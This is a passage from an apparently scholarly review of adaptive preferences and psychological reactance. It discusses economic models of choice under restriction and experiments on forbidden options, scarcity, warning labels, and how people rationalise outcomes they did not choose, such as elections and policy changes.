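The economist Christoph Vanberg (2014), in *Adaptive preferences, normative individualism, and individual liberty*, accepts that adaptive preferences capture much of human psychology but doubts von Weizsäcker's indirect argument for them. Von Weizsäcker argues that anti-adaptive preferences would make behaviour unpredictable, and that behaviour is in fact predictable. Vanberg replies that much behaviour is unpredictable, and that other theories could explain whatever regularity there is.

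He also questions what von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom, which says that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay where they are. This is plausible for learning the piano but less so for drinking. A drinker's preferences are adaptive because he grows attached to what he drinks, and he may prefer each week's consumption to the last, judged by his tastes at the time. But if he had seen the whole sequence in advance, he might well have refused to start. The rest of the theory concerns choices between baskets, whereas this axiom concerns choices between entire futures, and someone can prefer each basket to the last without wanting the whole sequence.

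Vanberg's most serious objection concerns freedom. In the example, V ranks 10 portions of meat and 3 of fish above 2 of meat and 8 of fish, but the woman who is used to the second diet would refuse the change. An economist who thinks V shows what is truly better for her could recommend forcing the change on her. Von Weizsäcker says that a choice is legitimate because it is the person's own, which seems to rule out forcing her. But Vanberg argues that if economists should just let people choose, they don't need a single correct ranking, and it no longer matters whether preferences are adaptive.

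The 2013 paper partly answers Vanberg's objection. It favours gradual improvement over searching for an optimum, and it gives a role to entrepreneurs, who launch products that most people would have voted against and are later glad to have. Nobody is forced to change, because buying the product is voluntary. The objection still applies to a government that changes everyone's circumstances at once. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, an open-access book from 2024, von Weizsäcker still holds that adaptive preferences make welfare economics possible and that economists should judge by individuals' own preferences.

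### A model of reactance

Von Weizsäcker's model cannot represent a reader who wants a book because an official has banned it. Tastes in the model depend on past consumption, and banning a book she has never read doesn't change what she has consumed. In *Reactance*, Ghersengorin and Boissonnet (2022) start instead from what people choose when an option disappears.

They take their example from Miami, where the county banned detergents containing phosphate. Some shoppers who had not been using phosphate detergent began to buy it in neighbouring counties, at extra cost. When all the detergents are available, such a shopper chooses a phosphate-free one. Once the local phosphate detergent is banned, she chooses phosphate detergent from a neighbouring county instead. In standard rational choice theory, removing an option that a person wasn't going to choose should not affect her choice.

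In general, an option x reacts to the absence of y if, for some z, the person chooses z from {x, y, z} but x from {x, z}. This pattern alone doesn't prove reactance. The local phosphate detergent may merely have made the phosphate-free one look good by comparison, which economists call the attraction effect. Ghersengorin and Boissonnet impose four conditions on choices to exclude other explanations.

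Under the most important condition, Expansion, an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. Together with the reversal, this implies that the shopper's choices from pairs form a cycle. She takes the phosphate-free detergent over the local phosphate one, the local phosphate one over the one in the next county, and the one in the next county over the phosphate-free one. A leading model of the attraction effect rules out such cycles, so offering her the options in pairs would distinguish the two explanations. The other conditions require her reactions to be consistent with one another. For instance, if buying on the black market is a reaction to losing the next county's shops, and buying in the next county is a reaction to losing the local ones, then buying on the black market must also be a reaction to losing the local ones.

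Their main theorem says that choices meet the four conditions exactly when the person can be described as choosing in two stages. She sorts the options into types, each associated with a particular freedom, and picks the best of each type by its ordinary value to her, u. She then compares these winners by a second value, v. For options good enough to satisfy her demand for that freedom, v equals u. For worse ones v is higher than u, because choosing them also asserts the freedom. Here are some invented figures for the shopper:

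| Detergent | Type | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphate-free, local shop | Phosphate-free | 6 | 6 |
| Phosphate, local shop | Phosphate | 5 | 5 |
| Phosphate, next county | Phosphate | 3 | 7 |
| Phosphate, black market | Phosphate | 1 | 8 |

Before the ban, the best phosphate detergent is the local one, which scores 5, so the shopper buys the phosphate-free one, which scores 6. After the ban, the best phosphate detergent is the one in the next county, which now scores 7. She drives there and buys it, although its ordinary value to her is 3 instead of 6 and the ban removed only a product she didn't buy. If the next county also bans phosphate detergent, she turns to the black market. In the model, v can rise in this way as the remaining options get worse, but only up to a point, after which she gives in.

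An observer can learn the types from people's choices. A shopper who sees the ban as an attack on her choice of detergent will react by buying detergent, while one who sees it as an attack on a right to pollute might buy a dirtier car.

In this model the ban raises only the value of the substitutes, and the local phosphate detergent is worth 5 to the shopper both before and after it. The model therefore describes reactance without a counteradaptive preference for the thing that was lost. A craving for something wholly out of reach would not show up in the model, because it uses only choices among options people can get. The shopper still fails Elster's no-reversal condition, since she ranks the phosphate-free detergent above the detergent sold in the next county before the ban and below it afterwards.

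Ghersengorin and Boissonnet also apply the model to an employer who can limit what a better-informed employee may do but can't pay her to choose well. If she is prone to reactance, the employer can either forbid even more, to remove the options she would take in protest, or allow the option she wanted in the first place. Her tendency to react may therefore leave her worse or better off. In another application, a reader loses access to a moderately biased newspaper that he was not going to read and switches to a more extreme one with the opposite bias.

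In this model v is never lower than u, so losing an option can make its substitutes more attractive but never less. The model therefore cannot describe a shopper who hears of the ban and decides that phosphates were never much good.

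## Experiments on options that are forbidden or removed

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966, long before economists modelled it. He wanted to know, among other things, why children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told and why the grass in the next field looks greener. Elster's paired proverbs leave open whether a ban will make people want something more or less, but Brehm specified conditions under which they should want it more, so experimenters can test his theory.

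### Brehm's theory, step by step

The theory starts with a freedom, by which Brehm meant something specific that a person believes she can do now or later, such as seeing a particular film on Saturday. According to Fukada's detailed exposition of Brehm's work, *Psychological reactance theory (1)* (1996), she must know that she may do it and think she is able to. Only her beliefs count, so a man who never imagined that he could join a club loses no freedom when the club bars him. Freedoms can also depend on the occasion. In Fukada's example, people feel free to crunch rice crackers with a friend at home but not at a concert.

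The next step is either a threat, which makes the freedom harder to use, or an elimination, which removes it for good. Reactance should be stronger if the freedom is important, if nothing else would meet the same need, and if the restriction takes away a large share of the person's freedoms. In *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of the theory, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) point out that psychologists have hardly tested the last two predictions. One early study supported the prediction about the share of freedoms lost, and a later one did not.

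A restriction can also imply further restrictions. In Brehm's example, Mr Brown wants a girl called Betty to babysit, and Mr Smith tells him he can't have her. If Smith gives no good reason, Brown may expect more interference from him, next week or in some other matter, and reacts to all these threats together. If Smith explains that Betty's mother has gone into hospital for emergency surgery, the threat covers only this evening. The threat is also limited if Smith is Betty's father, since a father has a say over what his daughter does but not over other children.

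Brehm insisted that even a well-justified restriction arouses some reactance. Fukada thinks that a good reason can also persuade Brown that he was never free to hire Betty that evening, in which case he has nothing to react to. Some physiological evidence supports Brehm. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, describe experiments in which people imagined that someone had refused to let them view a flat they might have rented. Their heart rates rose at once if the refusal was unjustified, and later if it came with reasons.

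Fukada (1998), in *Psychological reactance theory (3)*, groups the ways people can respond to reactance. They can do the forbidden thing. If the consequences would be too serious or it is unlikely to work, they can do something equivalent, or encourage someone like themselves to do it. They may become hostile to whoever imposed the restriction, or deny that it exists. They may also want the forbidden thing more and find it more attractive. Finally, they can give up. Brehm expected that once people were convinced a freedom was gone for good, their reactance would disappear, along with the extra attraction.

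This variety makes the theory hard to refute. If parents forbid a film and their daughter shouts at them but wants to see it no more than before, her reaction still fits the theory, because anger is one of the responses it allows. Only the rise in attraction is a counteradaptive preference, so studies of anger can't show how common such preferences are. Disobedience is also ambiguous, since the daughter may sneak into the cinema because she now wants to see the film more, or merely to show that she can.

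### A missing record and a blocked toy

The best-known test of whether removing an option makes it more attractive is the record experiment Elster relied on, reported by Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966) in *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*. Students rated several records, expecting to receive one as a gift. Some expected to choose it, and others expected to get one at random. The experimenters then announced that the record each student had ranked third was unavailable, and asked for new ratings. Students who had expected to choose raised their rating of the unavailable record, while those who had expected a random one lowered theirs.

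Both groups lost their third-ranked record for the same reason. If people wanted the record more because it was rare, or because they assumed it was popular, both groups should have raised their ratings. Because the record was ranked third, its rating could rise or fall, and few of the students would have picked it anyway.

That last feature is also a weakness. Mazis (1975), who worked on Miami's detergent ban, objected that early experiments with records and paintings found statistically significant effects but never took away anything that mattered to the students. It is impressive that losing a third-choice record has any effect. But according to the theory, reactance grows with the importance of the freedom, so these experiments can't establish how strongly people would react to losing a job or a home.

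Other early experiments tested children, and several measured what the children did rather than what they thought. Stephen Worchel, one of Brehm's collaborators, describes an experiment by Hammock and Brehm (1966) in his encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*. The children believed they could choose among several chocolate and candy bars. When the experimenter said that they should not choose a particular bar, they chose it.

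Brehm and Weinraub (1977) studied two-year-olds, who are too young for most explanations based on what a restriction signals. They put one toy behind a transparent barrier and another beside it. Some children faced a barrier low enough to reach over, and others faced a high one. The two toys were either alike, so that missing one hardly mattered, or different. Children were most likely to go for the blocked toy when the barrier was high and the toys were different, as Brehm's theory predicts. If the barrier had attracted them only because it was interesting in itself, it should have done so just as much when the toys were alike.

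However, only the boys behaved this way. The theory does not explain why a sheet of plastic would threaten a boy's freedom but not a girl's, so the experiment supports the theory only for the boys.

Age also matters. The online textbook page *Psychological Reactance* describes a study by Allen and Allen (1974) in which children ranked five toys, lost access to the one they had ranked third, and ranked them all again a few minutes later. Fourth graders moved the forbidden toy up, while preschoolers moved it down. The two studies may have measured different things, which is a simpler explanation than toddlers having reactance, losing it by nursery school and recovering it by the age of nine or ten. A small boy may reach for a blocked toy without liking it any more than he did before.

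Some later studies with records tested whether the extra attraction depends on the restriction, as Ovid thought. Worchel and Brehm argued in 1971 that people can recover a freedom by watching someone in their own group recover it. But *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom*, which reported two experiments with 96 German pupils aged 15 to 17, found that the effects of the restriction could outlast it. Each pupil expected to choose one of four records as a present, and then two of them became unavailable. If a record stays more attractive after people can have it again, its being out of reach no longer explains why they want it. The restriction may have started the change, but something else sustains it, perhaps the attention they paid to the record while it was missing.

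People can even react to restrictions on others. Steindl and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which women who watched an actor being shut out of a group's decision about what to discuss rated the discussion topics as more attractive than women who saw no exclusion did. The women who watched had lost nothing themselves, so the theory can explain their ratings only if they felt the actor's loss as their own or as a warning about what might happen to them. In a 2012 study, people from individualistic backgrounds raised their opinion of a removed option more when their own group had removed it, while people from collectivistic backgrounds did so more when outsiders had.

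### Two cookies or ten

The record experiment removed an option altogether, but many options only become harder to get. The psychologist Timothy Brock proposed in 1968 that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable". His commodity theory doesn't involve freedom. Worchel, Lee and Adewole tested it in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) with 146 female students at the University of North Carolina. Their analysis left out 12 students who were suspicious or refused to eat.

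Each student sat down at a table with a jar of chocolate chip cookies, supposedly to take part in consumer research. A second experimenter then came in. In some sessions he only checked the supply, so that the student had 2 cookies throughout or 10 throughout. In others he swapped her jar for his own, which took her from 10 cookies to 2 or from 2 to 10. He explained either that there had been a mix-up or that his participants had been eating more, or fewer, cookies than he had expected. The student then tasted a cookie and rated it. These are the average ratings in each case:

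| The jar | Wish to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 2, because others ate so many | 2.6 | 66 cents |
| From 10 to 2, by accident | 3.5 | 57 cents |
| 2 throughout | 4.2 | 51 cents |
| 10 throughout | 5.6 | 46 cents |
| From 2 to 10, by accident | 6.5 | 46 cents |
| From 2 to 10, because others ate so few | 7.0 | 38 cents |

The students who had 2 cookies throughout wanted another cookie more than those who had 10 throughout. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics, which is a large effect. Those who saw the supply shrink wanted another even more, especially if demand from other people had caused the shortage. The prices students suggested followed a similar pattern, although the difference between a constant 2 and a constant 10 could have been due to chance.

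Scarcity made the students want another cookie, but their opinions of how good the cookies tasted did not differ between the conditions. Everybody had eaten a cookie, so this is close to the test suggested earlier for the fox, which was to give it a grape. The result looks more like a change in wanting than a mistake about the cookie.

Reactance is only one possible reason for the change, and it explains the top half of the table better than the bottom half. Worchel and colleagues suggest that a student whose jar goes from 10 cookies to 2 feels her freedom shrink. But a student whose jar goes from 2 cookies to 10 has lost nothing, and she still wants a cookie less than one who had 10 all along. Simple contrast would explain both results, because students would judge the new number of cookies against the old one, so 2 would seem few and 10 would seem many. Worchel and colleagues mention this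 possibility, and their design doesn't rule it out.

They were more worried that the students had guessed the purpose of the study and were trying to oblige. So they repeated four of the conditions with 66 women, then questioned them closely about what they had suspected. Two independent judges, with a third for the doubtful cases, decided that 13 had worked out the hypothesis. Among the other 53, the results were in the same direction as before but weaker. The difference in wanting between a constant 2 cookies and a constant 10 fell to about two thirds of a standard deviation and was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the difference in price now was. The 13 who had guessed gave roughly opposite ratings, and rated the cookies that had become abundant highest.

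Worchel and colleagues found this reassuring, since women trying to please the experimenters would have exaggerated the effect, not reversed it. But scarcity had no detectable effect when all 66 women were included, so the replication succeeds only if one accepts the decision to exclude a fifth of them after they had given their ratings.

### Warnings and age limits

Labels usually mark a film or game as unsuitable for some people but leave it available. Bushman and Stack (1996) found that warnings increased people's interest in violent films on television. Bijvank and colleagues (2009) gave 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of invented video games, some with an age limit or a symbol for violence, and asked how much they wanted to play them. Both kinds of label made the games more attractive, even to children of seven or eight. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025)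 cite a 2013 study in which age limits made games more appealing to the children the limits were supposed to protect.

These studies measure how much people want the option, so they bear directly on forbidden fruit. But a label also gives information. A boy who likes violent games learns from the label that a game is violent, and he may want it more for that reason alone. To address this, Bushman and Stack compared labels that warned viewers about a film's violence with labels that only stated the film was violent. The warnings raised interest and the plain statements did not, as reactance theory predicts. However, people may still expect worse violence from a film with a warning than from one with a plain statement, which could also explain the result.

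Age limits are harder to interpret. To a twelve-year-old boy, "16" on a box means that the game is for older teenagers, and many boys his age would like to be older teenagers. They might therefore want the game even if nobody tried to stop them from buying it. The studies also measured only how much people said they would like to play an invented game, so they show an increase in stated interest but not how many people would go to any trouble to get the game.

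### Anger at a message

Most research on reactance in the past twenty years has been about persuasion. Participants read a message, such as an appeal to drink less, in forceful language ("you must") or mild language ("perhaps you could"). Researchers then measure reactance using a method that Dillard and Shen introduced in 2005, which combines participants' ratings of how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel with a count of the critical thoughts they write down.

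*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses in *Human Communication Research*, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, 0.17 with negative thoughts and 0.20 with reactance overall. A correlation of 0.20 is roughly what you would see if half of the participants read a forceful message and 60 per cent of them were annoyed, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Angrier people were somewhat less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). Whether a message described the benefits of following the advice or the harms of ignoring it made no difference to reactance.

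In a second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, to try to resolve inconsistent findings about how reactance affects persuasion. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, they excluded messages about helping others, such as appeals for organ donors, because people's motives might be different in those cases.

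These figures show that bossy language annoys people a little and makes them argue back, but none of them measures how much more people want something when it is forbidden. Someone who resents an order to drink less may like beer just as much as before. A link between resentment and wanting is plausible, because Brehm thought that anger and attraction have a common cause, but to test it researchers have to ask people how much they want the beer.

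Sensenig and Brehm reported in 1968 that people moved away from a position when someone's pressure on one issue implied a threat to their freedom on others. A master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, reused their method in two experiments, but the main analysis of the first did not support their finding. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had been feeling safe and certain, and no more than a supportive message did in people who felt uncertain.

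### Other reasons to want what is scarce

Even without a threat to their freedom, people could want something more when it is hard to get. They may take scarcity as a sign of quality, be curious about what they are missing, or want to own something that few others have.

Inferences about quality certainly explain part of the result of the cookie experiment, where a shortage raised the students' interest more when other people had eaten the cookies. Worchel and colleagues call this bandwagon reasoning. It can't be the whole explanation, because an accidental swap of jars also had an effect, though it gave no information about quality. The record experiment is less open to this explanation because both groups heard the same news.

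Curiosity doesn't explain the effect well when people already know what they are missing. The students had tasted the cookie, and the toddlers could see the toy through the barrier. But curiosity could explain much of the effect of labels, because nobody in those studies had seen the film or played the game, and a warning suggests that the film or game contains something remarkable.

The wish to be different from others doesn't explain the cookie results well. Someone with that wish should want a cookie less when everybody else is eating it, but that was when the students wanted it most. In the record experiment, a student who wanted to own something unusual should have wanted the missing record whether or not he had expected to choose. The motive may matter more for limited editions and other things that people can show to their friends.

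Choices are even harder to interpret than ratings. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin first circulated their paper modelling the Miami shopper as a theory of reactance. The retitled 2025 version, *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit*, calls the model "restriction-sensitive choice" and describes it as compatible with both reactance and commodity theory. A shopper who drives to the next county for phosphate detergent would make the same purchases whether she was defending her freedom or valued the detergent more because it now takes effort to get.

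A third possibility is that people who can't have what they most want look for something similar. This is the theory behind Guney and Richter's (2015) *An Experiment on Aspiration-Based Choice*, which gave people sets of options, some of them unavailable. Adding an unavailable option was more likely to change people's choices if it was the one they would have liked best. On this account, the shopper could buy a substitute for a missing product without resenting its absence or valuing it any more than before. But this would explain her drive only if the local phosphate detergent had been her favourite, and the puzzling shoppers in Miami were those who had not been using phosphates.

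An experiment that isolates reactance has to vary people's freedom while keeping the loss the same. The record experiment does this by varying whether people expected to choose, and the toy experiment comes close by varying how much the lost choice mattered. Both experiments are about fifty years old and involved small losses. There is far more evidence that scarcity or prohibition makes people want things more than there is that feeling less free is the reason.

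### Reactance as a way to reach a goal

Brehm called reactance a motivation, but he said little about how a threat to freedom makes a particular object more attractive. Schumpe and Leander try to explain this with goal systems theory, which treats the mind as a network linking goals to the means of reaching them. The stronger the link between a means and a goal, the more effective the means seems, and the more likely people are to choose it.

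The theory assumes that the links between a means and its goals have a limited total strength, so a means that serves two goals has a weaker link to each and seems less effective for either. Schumpe and Leander argue that the reverse happens when a means serves one goal and damages another. In their example, the worse chocolate chip ice cream seems for a person's diet, the more pleasure it seems to offer. They apply this to a teenager who takes drugs at a party. She wants to enjoy herself and also to keep her parents' rules, and because the drugs break those rules, they seem to her a more effective way to have fun. On this view, people sometimes do risky things because of the danger.

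In a pilot study, Schumpe told people about the harmful consequences of something they were doing. Those who were weakly committed to it became less willing to continue, while those who were strongly committed became more willing. If this holds up in larger studies, a warning could have opposite effects on casual and committed drinkers.

The explanation works less well for the records. A student who can't have a record doesn't harm any of his goals by wanting it, so there is no second goal to make the record seem better. The explanation works best for options that people can still choose but that conflict with another goal, such as a film with a warning label. Schumpe and Leander suggest that the theory could help to separate reactance from the attraction of taking risks, which implies that one can occur without the other.

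They also propose that reactance serves a general need for autonomy, and that anything else that meets this need should reduce reactance. Some evidence supports this. People who read a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance if it offered them two ways to protect themselves, sunscreen or clothing, than if it offered only one. In another set of experiments, participants who could first give their opinion of an unrelated product (a "decoy") reacted less against an advertisement and liked the advertised product better.

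Schumpe and Leander also cite a study of environmental activists. Some watched a video of a group fighting police at a building site, and others also watched a video about peaceful protest and negotiation. Those who saw both videos found the violent group less effective and were less inclined to join it. This shows that an alternative can make a means less attractive, but the researchers did not measure reactance, and nobody had forbidden the activists to join anything.

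The evidence so far is mostly about messages and advertisements, but the proposal also implies a prediction about options that people have lost. Suppose the students who lost their third-ranked record had been allowed to choose something else, such as a concert ticket, before they rated the record again. If they had wanted the record only to assert their freedom to choose, choosing a ticket should have satisfied them, and the record should have gone back to third place.

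## Experiments on outcomes people did not choose and cannot change

In the record experiment, the students who came to like the missing record less had expected a random gift, so they had no choice to defend. Most large events are also largely outside one person's control. A single voter doesn't decide who becomes president, and a student doesn't set her university's fees. If sweet lemons are common, people should like such an outcome more as it becomes more certain. This would go beyond the better-known finding that people justify their free choices by praising what they chose and criticizing what they rejected, because nobody has to justify a result that others imposed.

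Surveys had long found that people tend to consider likely events desirable. Kay and colleagues cite studies with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.54. But wishful thinking would produce the same correlation, since a voter who likes a candidate may expect him to win because she likes him. To test whether likelihood affects desirability, an experimenter has to change how likely an event seems and see whether people's opinion of it changes too. The psychologists McGuire and McGuire looked for such an effect in 1991 and found none. Kay and colleagues suspected that the undergraduates in that study didn't care enough about the events in question, such as higher ticket prices for major sports.

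### The Bush–Gore survey

They therefore chose an outcome that many people cared about, the American presidential election of November 2000. In the week before the vote, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall in Palo Alto and on the Stanford campus. There were 115 Democrats, 83 Republicans and 88 people who were independent or undecided. Each person read a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The five versions of the forecast ranged from a Gore victory by 51 per cent to 43, through a tie, to a Bush victory by the same margin. People then rated how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would each be for them, from 1 (strongly undesirable) to 9 (strongly desirable).

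Gore was the more popular candidate in this Californian sample. Women gave him 5.8 on average and Bush 4.2, and men gave them 5.3 and 4.5. The article shows the averages for each forecast only as graphs, but its test statistics allow one to calculate how closely the ratings followed the forecasts. A positive correlation here means that people found a candidate more desirable when the experts gave him a better chance:

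| | Ratings of Bush | Ratings of Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Democrats | about 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Non-partisans | no clear trend | no clear trend |

Republicans adjusted a good deal to both candidates, and the forecast accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in their ratings. Democrats adjusted less, and their trend for Bush fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The article also reports a test statistic of 16.83 for that trend, which would make it highly significant. The two numbers are inconsistent, and the figure of 0.17 relies on the p value because it fits the rest of the results better. The evidence that people warm to an opponent who is about to win therefore comes mainly from the 83 Republicans.

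Kay and colleagues say that reactance would suggest the opposite result, with a candidate becoming more attractive as his chances of winning fall. But a poor forecast doesn't take away anyone's freedom to vote for him, so their finding is compatible with Brehm's theory.

They attribute the non-partisans' indifference to having little at stake. If people had merely been following the crowd, those without a firm allegiance should have changed their ratings most. But the contrast between partisans and non-partisans is weaker than it looks. It was significant for ratings of Bush and narrowly missed significance for Gore, and the Democrats' trend for Bush was hardly larger than the negligible one among non-partisans.

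### Up or down

Kay and colleagues call the trend sour grapes when it concerns the candidate people preferred and sweet lemons when it concerns his opponent. These labels depend on how people would have rated the candidates without a forecast, which the survey didn't measure because everyone read one first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Republicans rated Gore 2 when he was behind and 3 when he was ahead. If they would have rated him 2 without a forecast, then his lead improved their opinion of him, which is sweet lemons. If they would have rated him 3, then the prospect of beating him lowered their opinion, and his lead didn't raise it. The people who read about a tie come closest to a neutral group, but the published tests fit a straight line through all five groups and so can't distinguish these cases.

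The election ratings are also harder to interpret because only two men could realistically win, so how desirable a Bush presidency is depends on the alternative. A Republican who decides that the candidates are not so different after all will rate Gore higher and Bush lower, though she has changed her mind only once. People may therefore use both rating scales to express a single comparison, which is a practical counterpart to Mongin's complaint that utility has no fixed zero.

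Surveys taken before and after elections do record people's initial opinions. Kay and colleagues mention one by Beasley and Joslyn in which people whose candidate had lost raised their opinion of the winner and lowered their opinion of the loser, which suggests that both changes occur together. But weeks of news coverage, a victory speech and a concession speech came between the two surveys, and these may have given voters good reasons to reconsider.

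The forecasts in the Bush–Gore survey may have done the same on a small scale. If most Americans are about to vote for Gore, a Republican might count that in Gore's favour. People also filled in some of the questionnaires in front of a researcher and may have wanted to sound like good losers.

### A change in tuition fees

Kay and colleagues designed their second study to deal with these last two problems. In an anonymous mass session, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was a very large or small increase or decrease. The students rated how desirable the change would be for them personally on a scale from 1 to 15, with 8 as neutral. The trustees' estimate did not indicate what other students thought.

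Again, people adjusted only when the stakes were high. Students objected less to a large increase when it was more likely (correlation 0.48), and a large decrease appealed to them less when it was unlikely (correlation 0.68). For small changes, the stated chance made no detectable difference. The 0.68 correlation is suspiciously high. If the trend was that strong for large decreases and absent for small ones, the difference between the two should have been much clearer than the one in the article, which only just reached significance.

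The result for large increases is the best evidence for sweet lemons in the paper. Elster and the economist George Loewenstein had suggested in 1992 that people dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely, but these students disliked a large increase less when they read that it was more likely. They still disliked it, however, and on average they always rated a fall in fees above a rise, so the averages meet Elster's no-reversal condition. The study also had no comparison group that read no estimate, so it cannot show whether reading "80 per cent" softened students towards the increase or reading "20 per cent" made them feel free to condemn it.

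The study also does not fully rule out a change of belief. The statement referred to national trends and Stanford's economic situation. A student told that a large increase was 80 per cent likely could infer that the university badly needed the money, and so object less to paying it.

A separate group of 183 students reported how likely they thought the changes were. Their average answers for the three stated chances were 4.3, 4.6 and 6.0 on a nine-point scale, so they barely distinguished 20 per cent from 50. They also doubted that fees would ever fall, regardless of what the trustees thought.

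### When the change arrives

In both of these studies the outcome was still in the future. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) tested whether people adjust further once an outcome takes effect. She compared attitudes in the days immediately before and after three real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a limited smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In all three cases, people viewed the new situation more favorably just after it began. She preregistered one of the studies, committing to its hypothesis and analysis in advance.

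The Trump study provides evidence, which the Bush–Gore survey could not, that the arrival of an outcome seems to matter in itself. Opinions changed when Trump took the oath, even though it was already practically certain the day before that he would become president. If opinions depended only on how likely an outcome seemed, they should hardly have changed.

All three studies measured people's opinions of what they now had to live with, so they are evidence of upgrading. They provide less evidence on whether people's desire for the lost option fell. A San Franciscan may decide that the ban on plastic bottles is sensible and still want a bottle as much as before.

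People can get much less new information in a few days than in the weeks between two election surveys, but they can still get some. An inauguration brings respectful news coverage, and people may learn within a day or two that a ban is less trouble than they feared. But neither explanation accounts for both the bottle ban and Trump's inauguration. Laurin also reports results that count against other explanations.

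The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports a practical conclusion, that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate opposition to it. The Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applies this to New York drivers facing a new road charge, but notes that how much attitudes shift depends on the person and the issue. For instance, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. That comparison is much weaker evidence than the field studies, because many things besides rationalisation can change public opinion in a year.

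Kay and colleagues drew partly on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see their social arrangements as legitimate, even when those arrangements harm them. A later experiment in this tradition, by Kay and others in 2005, failed to replicate in Japan. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Kakimoto and colleagues repeated the 2005 method in two preregistered experiments in 2026 and found the predicted effects in neither. This weakens the theory more than it weakens the result of the Bush–Gore survey, which doesn't depend on the theory being right.

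### Failing to foresee one's own adjustment

People who adjust to bad outcomes apparently don't expect to. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared how people expected to feel after a setback with how people actually felt. They called the mental processes that soften bad news a psychological immune system, and argued that people overlook it when predicting their feelings.

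One of their six studies included opinions of the outcome as well as feelings. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station at the University of Texas in 1994, when George W. Bush was challenging the governor, Ann Richards. Bush won, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone. The Richards supporters among them (10 according to the text of the article, 15 according to its table) gave these average answers on seven-point scales:

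| Richards supporters | Before the election | Prediction if Bush won | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good a governor Bush would be | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Their own general happiness | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Here the same people gave their opinion before and after, so the direction of the change is clear. Their opinion of Bush rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation, though they had expected it to stay the same. It was still below the middle of the scale, so they continued to think poorly of him, but less so than before. He had not yet taken office, so his actions as governor cannot explain the change, although he might have impressed them in the weeks after his victory. Gilbert and colleagues also asked about Richards but reported only the opinions of Bush, so the study does not show whether people came to think less of the candidate who lost.

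Most of their other results concern happiness, which can recover as life goes on, without any change of preference. A fox that has found a warm den may be cheerful while still valuing the grapes at 10. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.9 out of 7, while students who had recently been through one reported 5.4. Young academics expected to average 3.4 over the first five years after being refused tenure. Those who had been refused reported 4.7, but there were only seven of them.

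Their experiment with a job shows this more clearly. Women at the same university applied for a task that paid $25, and all were rejected. Half believed that a single business student had decided based on their answers to barely relevant questions. The others believed that three students had agreed unanimously based on answers to relevant questions. Those who made predictions expected to be about 2 points less happy ten minutes later, on a ten-point scale, however the decision was made. Their happiness fell by 1.3 points after the fair decision and not at all after the unfair one, probably because an unfair judge is easy to dismiss. But a woman who consoles herself that the judge was a fool may want the job as much as before, like Elster's passed-over employee.

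The size of the forecasting error is open to dispute. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that part of it comes from how researchers word their questions. A voter who has just imagined her candidate's defeat and is asked how happy she will be "in general" tends to answer how she will feel about the defeat. Weeks later, researchers ask about her general happiness without mentioning the election, and she answers about her life overall. Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who supported either Obama or McCain in 2008, asking some about their feelings in general and others about their feelings towards the result. Across their studies, people accurately predicted their feelings about an event. They overestimated only when the prediction and the later report both used the general question, and making that question clearer reduced the error.

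This objection applies to the Texan voters' happiness but not to their opinion of Bush, because both questions about that opinion named him. It may also apply less to the job experiment, because most people would still remember a rejection ten minutes later.

### Sincerity, and losers who do not come round

All of these studies rely on what people say, and a disappointed person may pretend to feel fine. Gilbert and colleagues thought this unlikely because their participants had willingly predicted that they would feel bad, and people in several conditions did admit to feeling bad. In the job experiment, participants who pretended would also have had to contradict a forecast they had made a few minutes earlier, which is embarrassing too. These arguments are good for reported happiness but weaker for political opinions, where a person may want to seem fair-minded without having changed her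 mind.

One possible check on whether people have really changed their attitudes, or are only being polite, is to ask them what they used to think. In the plan for an experiment called *Outcome Awareness of Rationalization*, researchers record an attitude, have people read an article, record the attitude again, and then ask people to recall the first one. They can then estimate whether the recalled attitude is closer to the first or to the new one. Someone who is only being polite should still remember what she thought before. If she sincerely remembers having always held her new view, the change is more than politeness.

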